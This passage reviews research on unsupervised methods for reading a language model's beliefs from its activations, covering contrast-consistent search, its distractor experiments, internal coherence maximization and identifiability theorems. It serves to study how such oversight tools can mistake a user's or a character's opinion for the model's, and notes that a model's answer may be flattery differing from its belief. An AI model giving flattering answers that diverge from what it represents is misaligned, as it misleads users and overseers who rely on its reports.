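Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems prove that these arbitrary probes exist, but not that training finds them or that a linear probe can express them. If CCS finds knowledge, something other than the loss must explain why, such as the shape of the activations, the prompt or the training procedure.

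### What a linear probe can fit

Whether a linear probe can fit an arbitrary labelling depends mainly on how many dimensions the activations have relative to the number of pairs. An output of 0.95 requires a score θ·φ̃(x) + b of about 2.94, and an output of 0.05 requires about −2.94, so n pairs give 2n linear equations for the weights. If the 2n activation vectors are linearly independent, which requires at least 2n dimensions, these equations have a solution for every labelling.

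Subtracting the means changes this slightly, because the activations in each set then add up to zero. The average scores on the "Yes" texts and on the "No" texts must therefore both equal b. If every pair has scores of 2.94 and −2.94 in some order, one average is the negative of the other, so both can equal b only if they are zero. Exactly half the labels must then be "yes". For these balanced labellings, 2n − 2 dimensions are enough if there are no further dependencies among the activations.

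With one prompt per question, a probe would need 1,198 dimensions to fit every balanced labelling of 600 questions, the usual size of Burns and colleagues' training sets. GPT-J, one of their models, has 4,096 activations per token, so a linear probe could fit them all. UnifiedQA has 1,024, so a linear probe could fit many labellings but not all of them at these exact values. However, Burns and colleagues usually trained on about nine prompts at once, which makes about 5,400 pairs, too many for a linear probe on either model to fit every labelling. Linearity therefore did restrict their probes, but this restriction has no special connection to truth.

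If a probe uses spare dimensions to fit an arbitrary labelling, more data will usually reveal it, so the problem is too little data rather than non-identifiability. The arbitrary labellings that still fit with more data are those that match something the model represents systematically, such as another person's opinion.

Unbalanced labellings are harder for CCS but not impossible. With three "yes" answers and one "no", scores in the ratio 1, 1, 1 and −3 average to zero and still give the right classification. CCS rules out only a labelling with the same answer throughout.

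This preference for balance can make a genuine truth feature harder to find. Suppose that, along some direction, the true text in each pair scores exactly t higher than the false one. The "Yes" text minus the "No" text then gives +t when the answer is yes and −t when it is no. If a share r of the answers are yes, the average difference is (2r − 1)t, and subtracting the means leaves 2(1 − r)t for the yes questions and −2rt for the no questions. With balanced labels, these are t and −t. With 90% yes, they are 0.2t and −1.8t, so a little noise can flip the sign for many of the yes questions, which make up most of the dataset. The variance along the truth direction also falls from t² to 0.36t², which makes the feature less prominent. If every answer is yes, subtracting the means removes the feature entirely.

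*Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that this happens in practice. CCS's accuracy declined considerably on film reviews once the label split reached 20/80, and on a textual entailment dataset once it reached 10/90. The post gives the example of asking whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic, where one hopes the answer is almost always no. A researcher would already need to know many of the answers to balance such a dataset.

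### Banana, Shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether unsupervised methods find features other than knowledge in practice. They used Chinchilla 70B, T5-11B, and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained to follow instructions. They compared CCS with two simpler methods that use the difference between the two activations in each pair. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and k-means sorts them into two clusters. In each experiment, they changed only the prompt and trained each method with 50 random seeds.

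In the first experiment, the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With an ordinary prompt, all three methods did well on Chinchilla. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, 50%. PCA and k-means instead predicted the added word with high accuracy, and so did many CCS probes, a substantial number of them perfectly. Other CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, did not.

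CCS can find such a feature even though both texts in a pair end in the same word, because the probe constructed in Theorem 1 detects how that word combines with "positive" or "negative". It gives a high output to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed", and a low output to the other two combinations. Averaging its outputs in the usual way gives "yes" for every Banana review and "no" for every Shed review. A probe that detected only "Banana" would give both texts in a pair the same output and have a high consistency loss. Subtracting the means removes the overall effect of "positive" and "negative", but not the effect of how they combine with the added word.

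The results varied across models and datasets. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant. With Chinchilla, PCA and k-means still found the topic when the task was to classify encyclopedia topics.

Real datasets don't have "Banana" added to them, so the next experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, and gave her opinion of the review, which was randomly chosen to be positive or negative. It then asked for the model's own view. On Chinchilla, all three unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and predicted the review's actual sentiment poorly. T5-FLAN-XXL gave a similarly clear result only when the prompt repeated her opinion several times.

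The method seems to have found a character's belief in place of the model's, but Farquhar and colleagues give another explanation that fits equally well. The prompt contains Alice's "positive" or "negative" followed by the answer's, and the probe may detect only whether the two words match. In that case, it has found a feature of the text and not anyone's belief. The experiment shows that the methods can miss the sentiment of the review, but not that they found a representation of what Alice thinks.

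The third experiment avoided this problem by not stating Alice's opinion. The task was to choose the topic of a short text from two options. The prompt began with three worked examples in which Alice deliberately gave the wrong answer for texts about companies, because she disliked capitalism, and answered correctly otherwise. Half the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla gave Alice's wrong answer for these texts but did well on other topics. PCA and k-means mostly gave the correct answer for companies, and T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate with either prompt.

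Word matching can't explain this result, because the prompt never gives Alice's answer to the test question. But the worked examples make her wrong answer the likely continuation of the text. The probes could therefore be tracking the answer the model is about to give, which in this design is always the same as Alice's.

The fourth experiment compared three reasonable prompts, with no added distraction, on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed around common misconceptions. The first prompt was a plain question about whether an answer was true or false. The second began with instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid myths, and the third attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. On Chinchilla, the plain prompt gave the worst accuracy, especially for PCA and k-means. The differences were less systematic on the other models, and T5-11B was mostly at chance.

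Farquhar and colleagues argue that such instructions should not affect a method that detects knowledge. This experiment is less decisive than the others, because Burns and colleagues had noted that CCS needs a model that is actively evaluating whether the input is true, and an instruction to be careful might make it do so. But the researcher would still have to choose a prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues could tell which one worked best only because they had the correct answers.

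### How much does the loss contribute?

Burns and colleagues also tried PCA on the differences between contrast pairs, which averaged 70.1%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Another method, which looked for a direction along which the differences formed two groups, reached 70.2%. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Scott Emmons pointed out in 2023 that the simpler methods achieved 97–98% of the accuracy of CCS, and he suggested that much of this accuracy came from the contrast pairs.

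A little algebra shows why the methods are so similar. After the means have gone, write the activations of a pair as

φ̃(x⁺) = m + d/2 and φ̃(x⁻) = m − d/2,

where m is what the two texts share and d is the difference between them. If b = 0, the probe's scores are θ·m + θ·d/2 and θ·m − θ·d/2. The two probabilities add up to 1 exactly when these scores are opposites, that is, when θ·m = 0. The consistency loss therefore pushes the probe to ignore what the texts share, and the confidence loss pushes it to make θ·d large in one direction or the other. PCA removes m by subtraction and then looks for the direction in which θ·d varies most. Both methods favour a direction that splits the differences strongly, whatever causes the split.

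In their fifth experiment, Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. In every case, the two methods agreed more often than independent methods with the same accuracies would. Two independent methods that are each right 80% of the time would agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of questions, so if two methods with that accuracy agree more often, they tend to make the same mistakes. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the consistency condition has little effect. It might be fairer to conclude that it adds little to the contrast pairs, since subtracting one text's activations from the other's already builds in much of the same condition.

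Later work on the loss supports this reading. In *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, Fry and colleagues (2023) used a different loss function and obtained a probe with very similar weights. Schouten and Bloem (2025) argued that the loss was only partly understood, and rewrote CCS as an eigenvalue problem, which PCA also involves. Their version performed similarly and has an exact solution, so it needs no random starting point.

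### Many directions with similar accuracy

Even when CCS finds a probe that answers questions well, other probes may do equally well. Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested this on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, using datasets on which a supervised probe was at least 90% accurate. Roger trained CCS probes one after another, requiring each probe's direction to be at right angles to all the earlier ones. Accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds. On UnifiedQA, it went from 92% to 91% after the first round.

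Roger concluded that there are many "truth-like" features, and that finding the one that represents the model's beliefs might be hard. Burns replied that 20 directions need not be 20 different features, because they might sort statements in roughly the same way. For example, if all true statements have the activations (1, 1, 1) and all false ones have (−1, −1, −1), the three axes are at right angles to one another, but each classifies every statement the same way. Burns also noted Roger's finding that removing the direction between the average true statement and the average false one reduced both CCS and supervised probes to chance. Burns took this as a sign that there is functionally only one such feature.

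Comparing accuracies can't settle this disagreement. If one probe is right on 92% of a set of questions and another is right on 91% of the same set, they disagree on at most 17% of the questions, and perhaps on only 1%. But we would expect even probes for different things to agree on ordinary questions, since the truth, the model's belief and a well-informed person's opinion usually coincide. To find out whether the probes differ in a way that matters, one would have to compare them on questions where those three don't coincide.

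Roger also found that untrained linear probes with random weights averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. This is partly because labels were used to choose each probe's sign. A random direction is as likely to point towards falsehood as towards truth, so accuracy would average 50% without this step. Chance for this procedure is therefore well above 50%, and Roger recommended comparing CCS with random probes. A later comparison of probing methods by Anthropic includes this baseline. CCS did beat random probes, and Burns considered the margin large because going from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors.

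The probes were also less consistent than the method's name suggests. On new questions, they sometimes classified both texts in a pair as true, or both as false, with high confidence. Their loss was sometimes above 0.2, the loss of a probe that outputs 0.4 for every text. They could still be accurate because the more confident of the two outputs was usually right.

### What remains of the original case

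Contrast pairs and a simple unsupervised method can still often recover correct answers from a model's activations. Roger found that a single CCS probe worked across several datasets with little loss of accuracy, so the method was probably not just exploiting a different quirk in each dataset. In the experiments with Alice and "Banana", the researchers deliberately made another feature prominent, and that feature had less effect on the results for the instruction-trained model.

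Burns and colleagues ran CCS ten times and kept the probe with the lowest loss, but the theorems give no reason to expect this probe to track knowledge, so the argument for why CCS works fails. The method instead assumes that truth is the most prominent of the features that depend on how the question combines with the answer. This may hold for an ordinary film review with an ordinary prompt, where a researcher can test it against labels, but success there doesn't establish that it holds for questions nobody has labels for.

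One response is to remove the distracting features. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) groups the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately before applying a method such as CCS. If the clusters correspond to "Banana" and "Shed", the effect of the added word is the same throughout each cluster, and subtracting the cluster's mean removes it. If the clusters corresponded to true and false answers, the same operation would remove the information that separates them. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish the model's own knowledge from knowledge the model simulates.

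One could also require more than consistency with negation, or accept that several candidates will remain and hope there are few. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that either would be enough, because a capable model can represent the beliefs of many people, and those beliefs may be just as consistent as the model's own.

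## Do richer logic and mutual predictability narrow the candidates?

Consistency with negation is only one of the laws of logic. Someone who believes that a river froze last night and that the bridge over it is closed should also believe the two claims joined by "and". Requiring a readout to obey every such law would be a much stricter test than the one used in CCS, so perhaps few candidates would pass it.

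### What the laws of logic leave open

The statements "the river froze last night" (p), "the temperature fell below zero" (q) and "the bridge is closed" (r) can each be true or false, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible assignments, called valuations. A valuation also determines the truth of every compound sentence built from these statements. "p and q" is true when both parts are true, and "p implies q" is false only when p is true and q is false.

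A law of propositional logic, such as "p or not p", is true in every valuation, so these laws rule out none of the eight valuations. For n statements, they rule out none of the 2ⁿ.

Adding the premise "p implies q" removes the two valuations in which the river froze but the temperature stayed above zero, one with the bridge open and one with it closed. Six remain. But the premise is a fact about water, not a law of logic, so a researcher who adds it is in effect labelling one sentence as true. The researcher could instead use only the implications that the model accepts, but those are among the beliefs the readout was supposed to find.

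Such premises also narrow the candidates slowly. If 100 statements are arranged in 50 pairs, one implication per pair rules out only one of the four combinations of truth values, so 3⁵⁰ valuations remain, or about 7 × 10²³.

Hänni, writing for a group that included Laurito, described how one could search for a readout that obeys all the rules of inference. The rule that lets us infer Q from P and "P implies Q" means that P, "P implies Q" and "not Q" can't all be true. If t is the readout's output, this gives the condition

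min{t(P), t(P implies Q), 1 − t(Q)} = 0,

and training can penalise any departure from it. Outputs of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 would give a minimum of 0.8, which is a serious violation. All eight valuations meet the condition exactly. Hänni offered this as a proposal, without experiments, and warned that a model might not read "implies" as a logician does. One remedy would be to use only simple sentences, such as claims that a famous building's height lies between two values.

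Richer logic removes arbitrary features. Suppose every prompt, including those about compound sentences, ends in "Banana" or "Shed" at random, and a readout labels a sentence true whenever its prompt ends in "Banana". For a sentence of the form "p and q", the readout's label will be consistent with its labels for p and q only half the time. Its chance of passing 20 such checks is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million. Farquhar and colleagues expect that methods with further consistency conditions could avoid distractions this crude.

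### Conjunctions and the sign

Negation doesn't determine which side of a readout means "true", so Burns and colleagues suggested using sentences joined by "and" to identify it. We can see why this works by reversing every value.

| | p | q | p and q | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | true | false | false | yes |
| Everything reversed | false | true | true | no |

If exactly one of p and q is true, the reversed readout labels "p and q" true but one of its parts false, which is inconsistent. Reversing every value turns the truth table for "and" into the one for "or", and the two tables differ only when one part is true and the other false. The reversed values are therefore consistent when p and q are both true or both false, but a single pair with different truth values is enough to exclude the reversed readout.

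The gain is just one bit. Suppose p is true and q is false. A readout that reverses both truth values but works out "p and q" from the reversed values gives false, true and false, which is another valuation that logic allows.

Without compound sentences, even an elaborate consistency measure can fail to show which end of a probe's scale means "true". Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, ran CCS on matched harmful and safe statements in 16 models and defined two measures of how consistently a probe treats opposite statements. Swapping the scores of the harmful and safe statements leaves both measures unchanged. A model that accepted every harmful claim would therefore look as consistent as one that accepted every safe claim, and telling them apart would require labels.

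### Degrees of belief

A model may be 70% confident that the river froze, in which case the laws it should obey are those of probability. Hänni uses a theorem that says when a set of credences is coherent. It is coherent exactly when one can produce it by spreading weights over the valuations:

P(A) = Σ w(v) v(A),

where v(A) is 1 if A is true in valuation v and 0 if it is false, and the weights w(v) are non-negative and add up to 1.

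Two statements, p and q, have four weights. The first believer below gives 0.6 to "both true", 0.1 to "only p", 0.2 to "only q" and 0.1 to "neither". The second gives 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, in the same order.

| Credence in | p | q | p and q | p or q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First believer | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Second believer | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Average of the two | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 |

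In every row, the credences in p and q have the same sum as the credences in "p and q" and "p or q", as probability theory requires. The believers in the first two rows disagree about almost everything, but both are coherent. The third row is also coherent, although nobody holds those credences. If the first believer were the model and the second the user, a readout halfway between them would pass every test. All consistent believers and all their averages are coherent, so coherence gives no reason to choose one of them.

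Richer logic fixes the scale of the credences, which negation alone doesn't. Suppose a readout replaces each credence x with x²/(x² + (1 − x)²), which exaggerates confidence. A credence of 1/3 becomes 0.2 and one of 2/3 becomes 0.8, so a statement and its negation still add up to 1. But if three runners each have a 1/3 chance of winning a race, the distorted credences add up to only 0.6. A check on three exclusive outcomes would therefore expose the distortion.

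### How many believers does a model represent?

Farquhar and colleagues doubted that further conditions would help, because the beliefs of a simulated person can satisfy them too. Burns had considered this difficulty in 2022 and thought it manageable, because a model reading an ordinary question should represent only a few truth-like features. Representing whether a claim is true, or whether people would think it true, may help the model, but representing what Bill Gates in particular would think is much less likely to help. A researcher could then list the features and pick out the model's belief with one to three more bits of information. Burns thought that even needing ten bits, enough to choose among 1,024 candidates, might not make the problem very different.

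Huben (2022), in *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, expected a much longer list of candidates, because a model that is good at role-play can capture much of the range of human viewpoints. Farquhar and colleagues agreed, arguing that a model that predicts internet text would benefit from features for superstitions and for the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous people.

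The two sides are partly talking about different things. A model might be able to simulate thousands of viewpoints but compute only two or three while reading a question about rainfall. Burns's claim is about how many viewpoints the model computes, and it seems plausible for a neutral prompt. It is less plausible when the user has argued for a political position earlier in the conversation, which is where we would most want to separate the model's belief from the user's.

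Neither side says how many rival viewpoints there are, but Laurito and colleagues found some evidence that rival viewpoints are less prominent than the experiments with Alice suggested. When they repeated the test on Mistral-7B with Alice's opinion stated, only a few CCS probes followed her opinion, although most still failed to predict the review's sentiment. On other models, her opinion often distracted the probes, but less than in the original experiment. When her opinion was unstated, they could not reproduce the original result on any of the three models they tried.

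Drawing up the list is hard. Burns suggested finding one truth-like feature and then looking for another that is uncorrelated with it. This search would miss a second well-informed believer, because well-informed believers mostly agree and their beliefs are therefore strongly correlated. If we allow correlation, the search can return near-copies of the first feature, or averages like the one in the table.

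Suppose we had the list anyway. Choosing among eight candidates takes three bits of information, but a label provides information only if the candidates classify that sentence differently. If all eight classify "Paris is in France" as true, labeling it true rules out none of them.

Burns proposed using questions that a very capable model can answer and no person can. A readout of human opinion should stay near 50% on them, while the model's belief should be close to 0 or 1. This would rule out a readout that tracks a cautious human viewpoint. But people are often confident about things they don't know. A model might also simulate an expert who knows more than any person, and that expert's answers would be as confident as the model's own.

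Truth labels on disputed questions would rule out viewpoints that are wrong about them, as a label for the age of the Earth rules out a young-Earth creationist's. But where the model itself is mistaken, the same labels would rule out its belief and keep that of a simulated expert who is right. Another test is to keep the question fixed and change who is asking it. A readout of the user's opinion should then change with the user, while the model's belief should mostly stay the same. This test goes beyond consistency because it intervenes on the input.

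The list of candidates might also not include the model's beliefs, because a model trained only to predict human text may have features for what various people would say but no separate feature for what it believes. Burns guessed that the models of 2022 might be like this, and expected a separate feature to appear only in models that know things people don't.

### Internal coherence maximization

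Hänni states that for any search of this kind to succeed, the conditions we impose must rule out everything else that is at least as natural for the model as the concept we are looking for. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) introduced internal coherence maximization (ICM), a method that relies directly on this naturalness.

ICM doesn't use activations. It starts with a list of unlabelled examples x₁, x₂ and so on, such as claims to judge true or false, and searches for the set of labels y₁, y₂ and so on with the highest score. The score has two parts. The first, mutual predictability, is

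Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and their labels),

where P is the probability that the model gives to a label after seeing the others in its prompt. The second is the number of contradictions among the labels, such as two different answers to the same sum both marked as true. The total score is α times the first part minus the second, and Wen and colleagues started with α = 50.

Mutual predictability is high when the labels follow a pattern that the model can recognise. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.95 based on the others, 100 examples score 100 × log 0.95, or about −5. If the labels are random and the model gives each a probability of 0.5, they score about −69. Identical labels could score close to the maximum of 0, and the penalty for contradictions is meant to exclude them.

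The search begins with about eight examples labelled at random and then repeats four steps:

1. Pick an example, preferably one that could contradict an example already labelled.
2. Give it the label that the model finds most likely in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent ways of labelling the two examples involved and keep the best.
4. Accept the change if the score goes up. If the score changes by some amount Δ below zero, accept the change anyway with probability exp(Δ/T).

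The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. The search has a 61% chance of accepting a drop of 5 in the score when T is 10, and less than a 1% chance when T is 1. Accepting such drops early on lets it escape poor initial labels. Even when Wen and colleagues started it with eight wrong labels, accuracy on one task fell only moderately.

They then used the labels that ICM had found to train Llama 3 models that had been pretrained but not trained as chatbots. The tasks were to judge solutions to school mathematics problems (GSM8K), judge answers to questions about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), and choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies (Alpaca).

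| Accuracy (%) | CCS | ICM | Supplied labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (correct) |
| TruthfulQA | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (correct) |
| Alpaca | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (crowdsourced) |

ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels and did better than training on crowdsourced ones. In another task, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. People scored about 60%, while ICM reached 79.7%, again close to the result with correct labels. ICM had therefore brought out an ability in the model that its human judges lacked. Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a version of Claude 4 Sonnet as an assistant. On average, it scored about as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels.

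Wen and colleagues concluded that mutual predictability was a more important term than logical consistency. Removing the penalty for contradictions made the results only moderately worse on TruthfulQA. On Alpaca, however, the penalty was essential, because without it the search almost always gave every example the same label.

### What does ICM identify?

Wen and colleagues illustrate the score's two terms with four claims: lying is more harmless than honesty, honesty is more harmless than lying, cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and writing correct code is more harmless than cheating. Under logical consistency, exactly one claim in each pair should be true, which leaves 4 of the 16 possible labellings. Mutual predictability disfavours the two that pair honesty with cheating or lying with correct code, because no single concept explains them well. The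 remaining two are "honesty and correct code are more harmless" and its exact opposite.

The opposite labelling also follows a pattern, since reading "harmless" as "harmful" would produce it. The model assigns it a lower probability because of how it interprets "harmless", so the final choice depends on the wording of the claims and the model's interpretation of that wording.

ICM thus finds the concept that is most natural to the model, given the prompt. Another result supports this. Wen and colleagues randomly corrupted correct labels until they matched the accuracy of ICM's, and the model did substantially worse with the corrupted labels. ICM's mistakes are therefore probably not random, and the researchers suspect that its labels fit the model's own understanding of the task.

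They also designed a task on which the method should fail. In each pair of poems, only one mentioned the sun, and that poem counted as the better one. The model was prompted only to pick the better poem, and ICM did no better than chance. The sun rule is perfectly consistent, since it never ranks two poems above each other. But nothing in the prompt pointed to the rule, and the model has its own criteria for a good poem.

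When a prompt ends with "I think this claim is", the most natural completion might be what the model believes, or what an educated person would answer. ICM's high accuracy on TruthfulQA and GSM8K doesn't distinguish between the two, because an educated person would also be right on most of those questions. ICM also relies on the model's predictions of text, so it lacks the independence from the model's outputs that made activations attractive.

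### Removing a salient feature

If a method finds whatever is most salient, one remedy is to make the competing features less salient. Cluster normalisation, the earlier repair by Laurito and colleagues, does this by normalising each cluster of contrast pairs separately. To avoid removing truth along with the distracting features, it clusters the pairs by the average of their two activations. The difference between the activations, which should contain the information about truth, cancels out of that average. This precaution works only if the average carries no information about which answer is right.

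On Mistral-7B, this raised CCS's accuracy from 53% to 77% and PCA's from 51% to 81% when the film reviews had random words added. When the prompt included Alice's opinion, CCS rose from 56% to 77%, but PCA rose only from 68% to 69%. When Laurito and colleagues changed the instructions without adding a distraction, the choice of instructions affected accuracy as much as before.

### Harder tests in 2026

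Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argued that the usual test data are too easy for these methods, because truth is often the most salient feature, the labels are balanced, and every question has an answer that the model can give. They built datasets without these advantages and ran CCS, PCA and several other methods on Llama 3.1 models. Instead of ICM, they used a related method that takes less compute. It labels examples by prompting, puts the labels into new prompts, and repeats. In earlier work, its labels were about as accurate as ICM's, but ICM itself has not been tested on these datasets.

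In the first test, each mathematics problem came with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the researchers added a distracting feature to one of them at random. When the prompt said that a professor had given one of the answers, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation in one solution changed most accuracies by less than 5 points, and a change of grammatical tense changed most by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion lowers accuracy the most because it is the most salient feature to the model. Cluster normalisation did not appreciably improve accuracy in this test.

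Another dataset, LIAR, labels political statements for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. Every method's answers matched political leaning better than correctness when the prompt was about whether a statement was left-wing. The same was true of every method except ensembles of PCA probes when the prompt was about whether the statement was factually correct. Even a clearly worded prompt therefore may not select the right concept. Wording can sometimes help, since the prompting method did resist a similar confusion between toxic and sexually explicit comments.

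Compared with training on balanced data, CCS and PCA did much worse when every mathematical solution in the training data was correct, but as well or better when every solution was incorrect. Subtracting the means should remove the truth feature in both cases, so the algebra of the normalisation doesn't explain the difference.

The last test mixed mathematical solutions with political claims about how things ought to be, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good readout should score the mathematical solutions as clearly true or false and the political claims somewhere in between. Canavan and colleagues measured this by the share of the variance in scores that came from variation among the mathematical solutions. The share is 50% if a method treats both kinds of claim alike, and close to 100% if it gives clear verdicts only on mathematics. No method that worked without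 labels for the task reached 60%, although some separated correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC above 0.8. If the average score is the same for both kinds of claim, a share below 60% means that the variance of the political scores is more than two-thirds that of the mathematical scores. Checking for logical consistency would not have revealed this problem, because a readout that calls every conservative claim true and every liberal one false can be perfectly coherent.

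Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, separately and together. One was to combine up to 256 probes, either random or PCA components, in the hope that some would track the truth. The other was to add labelled examples of an easy task, comparing the sizes of two numbers. The ensembles made the methods more robust to some of the distracting features, and those built from PCA probes resisted political leaning on LIAR. A probe trained only on the number comparisons did best at spotting malicious computer commands when the training data were at least 99% safe. Its AUROC was 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where no other method exceeded 0.75, but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. No method did well on all the tests.

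## What do assumptions about structure make identifiable?

No method can identify independent hidden variables from unlabelled data if the function that mixes them could be any nonlinear function. Extra assumptions about how the data arose, or about how a network makes its predictions, can make the variables identifiable, and several theorems establish exactly how much ambiguity remains. To apply one of these theorems to beliefs, a researcher has to check that its assumptions hold for a language model and that the variable it identifies is a belief.

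### Contexts that change the hidden variables

Two independent standard normal variables, s₁ and s₂, have the same joint distribution as their rotated versions, (s₁ − s₂)/√2 and (s₁ + s₂)/√2. Suppose the data come from two contexts, and we know which context each data point belongs to. Both variables have variance 1 in the first context, but s₁ has variance 4 in the second. The covariance of the rotated pair is half the difference between the two variances, so it is 0 in the first context and 1.5 in the second. Requiring independence in both contexts therefore rules out this rotation.

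*Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* extends this idea to nonlinear mixing. It assumes that the hidden variables z₁, …, zₙ are independent within each context:

p(z₁, …, zₙ | context) = p(z₁ | context) × … × p(zₙ | context).

The observations are f(z) plus noise, where f is the same in every context and never sends two different values of z to the same point. The context changes k parameters of the distribution of each of the n variables in z. For a normal variable whose mean and variance both change, k is 2. The theorem requires nk + 1 contexts that differ enough for their parameter changes to be linearly independent, so two such variables need five contexts and ten need 21.

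Under these conditions, one can recover certain functions of the hidden variables (z and z² for a normal variable) up to an invertible matrix and a constant shift. With k of at least 2 and some smoothness conditions, the matrix cannot mix different variables, so each recovered variable depends on only one true variable, although its order and scale remain unknown. But if the variables are normal and only their means change, one still cannot rule out the rotation. In the example above, moving the mean of s₁ from 0 to 3 would leave the covariance of the rotated pair at zero.

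In a simulation with five hidden variables and 40 contexts, a method based on this theorem recovered the variables with an average correlation above 0.95. Three similar methods that ignored the context failed.

For beliefs, the hidden variables might be the model's confidence and the user's, and the context might be the topic. The theorem allows the two to be correlated overall, as long as they are independent within each topic. This independence is unlikely, because a competent model and a competent user will usually agree within a topic too. The researcher could remove this agreement by making the correct answer part of the context, but that requires labels, and it doesn't help where the model and the user share a misconception.

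The theorem also covers only continuous data. The published version claimed that it covered discrete data too, but the researchers later found an error in that part of the proof and withdrew the claim. Their experiments still suggest that identification may be possible with discrete data. Activations are continuous numbers, but a network computes them from text, which is discrete.

### What equal predictions imply

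Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a theorem that applies directly to language models and doesn't require independent hidden variables. It uses the last step of the computation, in which the model compares its last-layer activations for a text x, written f(x), with a vector g(y) for each possible next token y:

p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

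where the sum runs over all tokens y′.

Suppose a second model, with f′ and g′, gives every token the same probability after every text. If we divide the probabilities of two tokens, y₁ and y₀, the sums cancel. Taking logs then gives

f′(x)·(g′(y₁) − g′(y₀)) = f(x)·(g(y₁) − g(y₀)).

This is one linear equation for f′(x). If the vectors have M coordinates, M such equations determine f′(x), provided that the differences between token vectors are linearly independent in both models, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. Then f′(x) = Af(x), where A is an invertible matrix that is the same for every text.

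The condition requires at least M + 1 tokens, which is easy to satisfy. The smallest GPT-2 model has 768 coordinates in its last layer and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

This theorem shows that two models with the same predictions have the same information in their last layers, up to a linear transformation. It doesn't recover a hidden variable behind the text. It also doesn't cover earlier layers, so it gives no guarantee for a probe in the middle of the network.

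Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The models' last layers were closer to being linear transformations of one another than the three earlier layers tested. This agrees with the theorem but is a loose test of it, because the four models have different widths and don't make identical predictions.

### Readability without salience

The theorem has a converse that matters for methods based on salience. Take any invertible matrix A, and replace f by Af and g by the inverse transpose of A times g. The model's predictions don't change, because

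(Af)·(A⁻ᵀg) = fᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg = f·g.

A linear probe with weights w can be adapted in the same way. With weights A⁻ᵀw, it gives every text the same score as before. Linear probes can therefore read the same information from the last layer of either model.

However, the direction of greatest variance may change. Suppose the last layer has two coordinates, one for the user's opinion and one for the model's belief. They are uncorrelated, and each is positive as often as it is negative. The matrix A = diag(10, 1) multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and leaves the second unchanged.

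| | Original model | Rescaled model |
|---|---|---|
| User's opinion | ±1 | ±10 |
| Model's belief | ±2 | ±2 |
| User's opinion as a share of the variance | 20% | 96% |
| Vector for "Yes" minus vector for "No" | (0.5, 1) | (0.05, 1) |
| Log-odds of "Yes" when both are positive | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 | 0.5 + 2 = 2.5 |

Principal component analysis would pick out the model's belief in the first model and the user's opinion in the second, even though the two models' predictions are indistinguishable. A probe that reads only the second coordinate would work equally well in both.

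All the equivalent models share linear readability, but not salience as measured by variance. The lowest possible CCS loss is also the same in both models, since it depends only on the scores that linear probes can give. But training may end at different probes, because its steps depend on the scale of the activations. A researcher could avoid the dependence on scale by ranking directions by a ratio of two variances, such as the variance of the differences between contrast pairs divided by the variance of their averages. Rescaling changes both variances by the same factor, so all the equivalent models would share this ratio. The researcher would still have to argue that beliefs score highest on it.

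*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) drops the diversity condition and allows the two models to have different widths. The linear relation then holds only for the parts of the activations that affect the predictions. For example, if the last layer has three coordinates but the differences between token vectors all lie in the plane of the first two, the third coordinate doesn't affect the predictions. It could contain noise or a belief, and two models with identical predictions could differ there in any way.

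Marconato and colleagues proved a theorem about how models represent a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?", that follows a text s. A model represents q linearly if its activations after q are a fixed linear function of its activations before q, plus a constant, at least in the directions that matter for the answer. A linear probe on the activations for s can then calculate the probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no" after q. The theorem is that either all models with the same predictions represent q linearly or none do, provided that the directions involved affect the predictions.

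If the question is "Is this statement true?", the probe predicts the answer the model would give, even if that answer is flattery. The theorem therefore can't be used to distinguish the model's belief from its answer. It shows only that if the answer is linearly accessible in one model, it is linearly accessible in every equivalent model.

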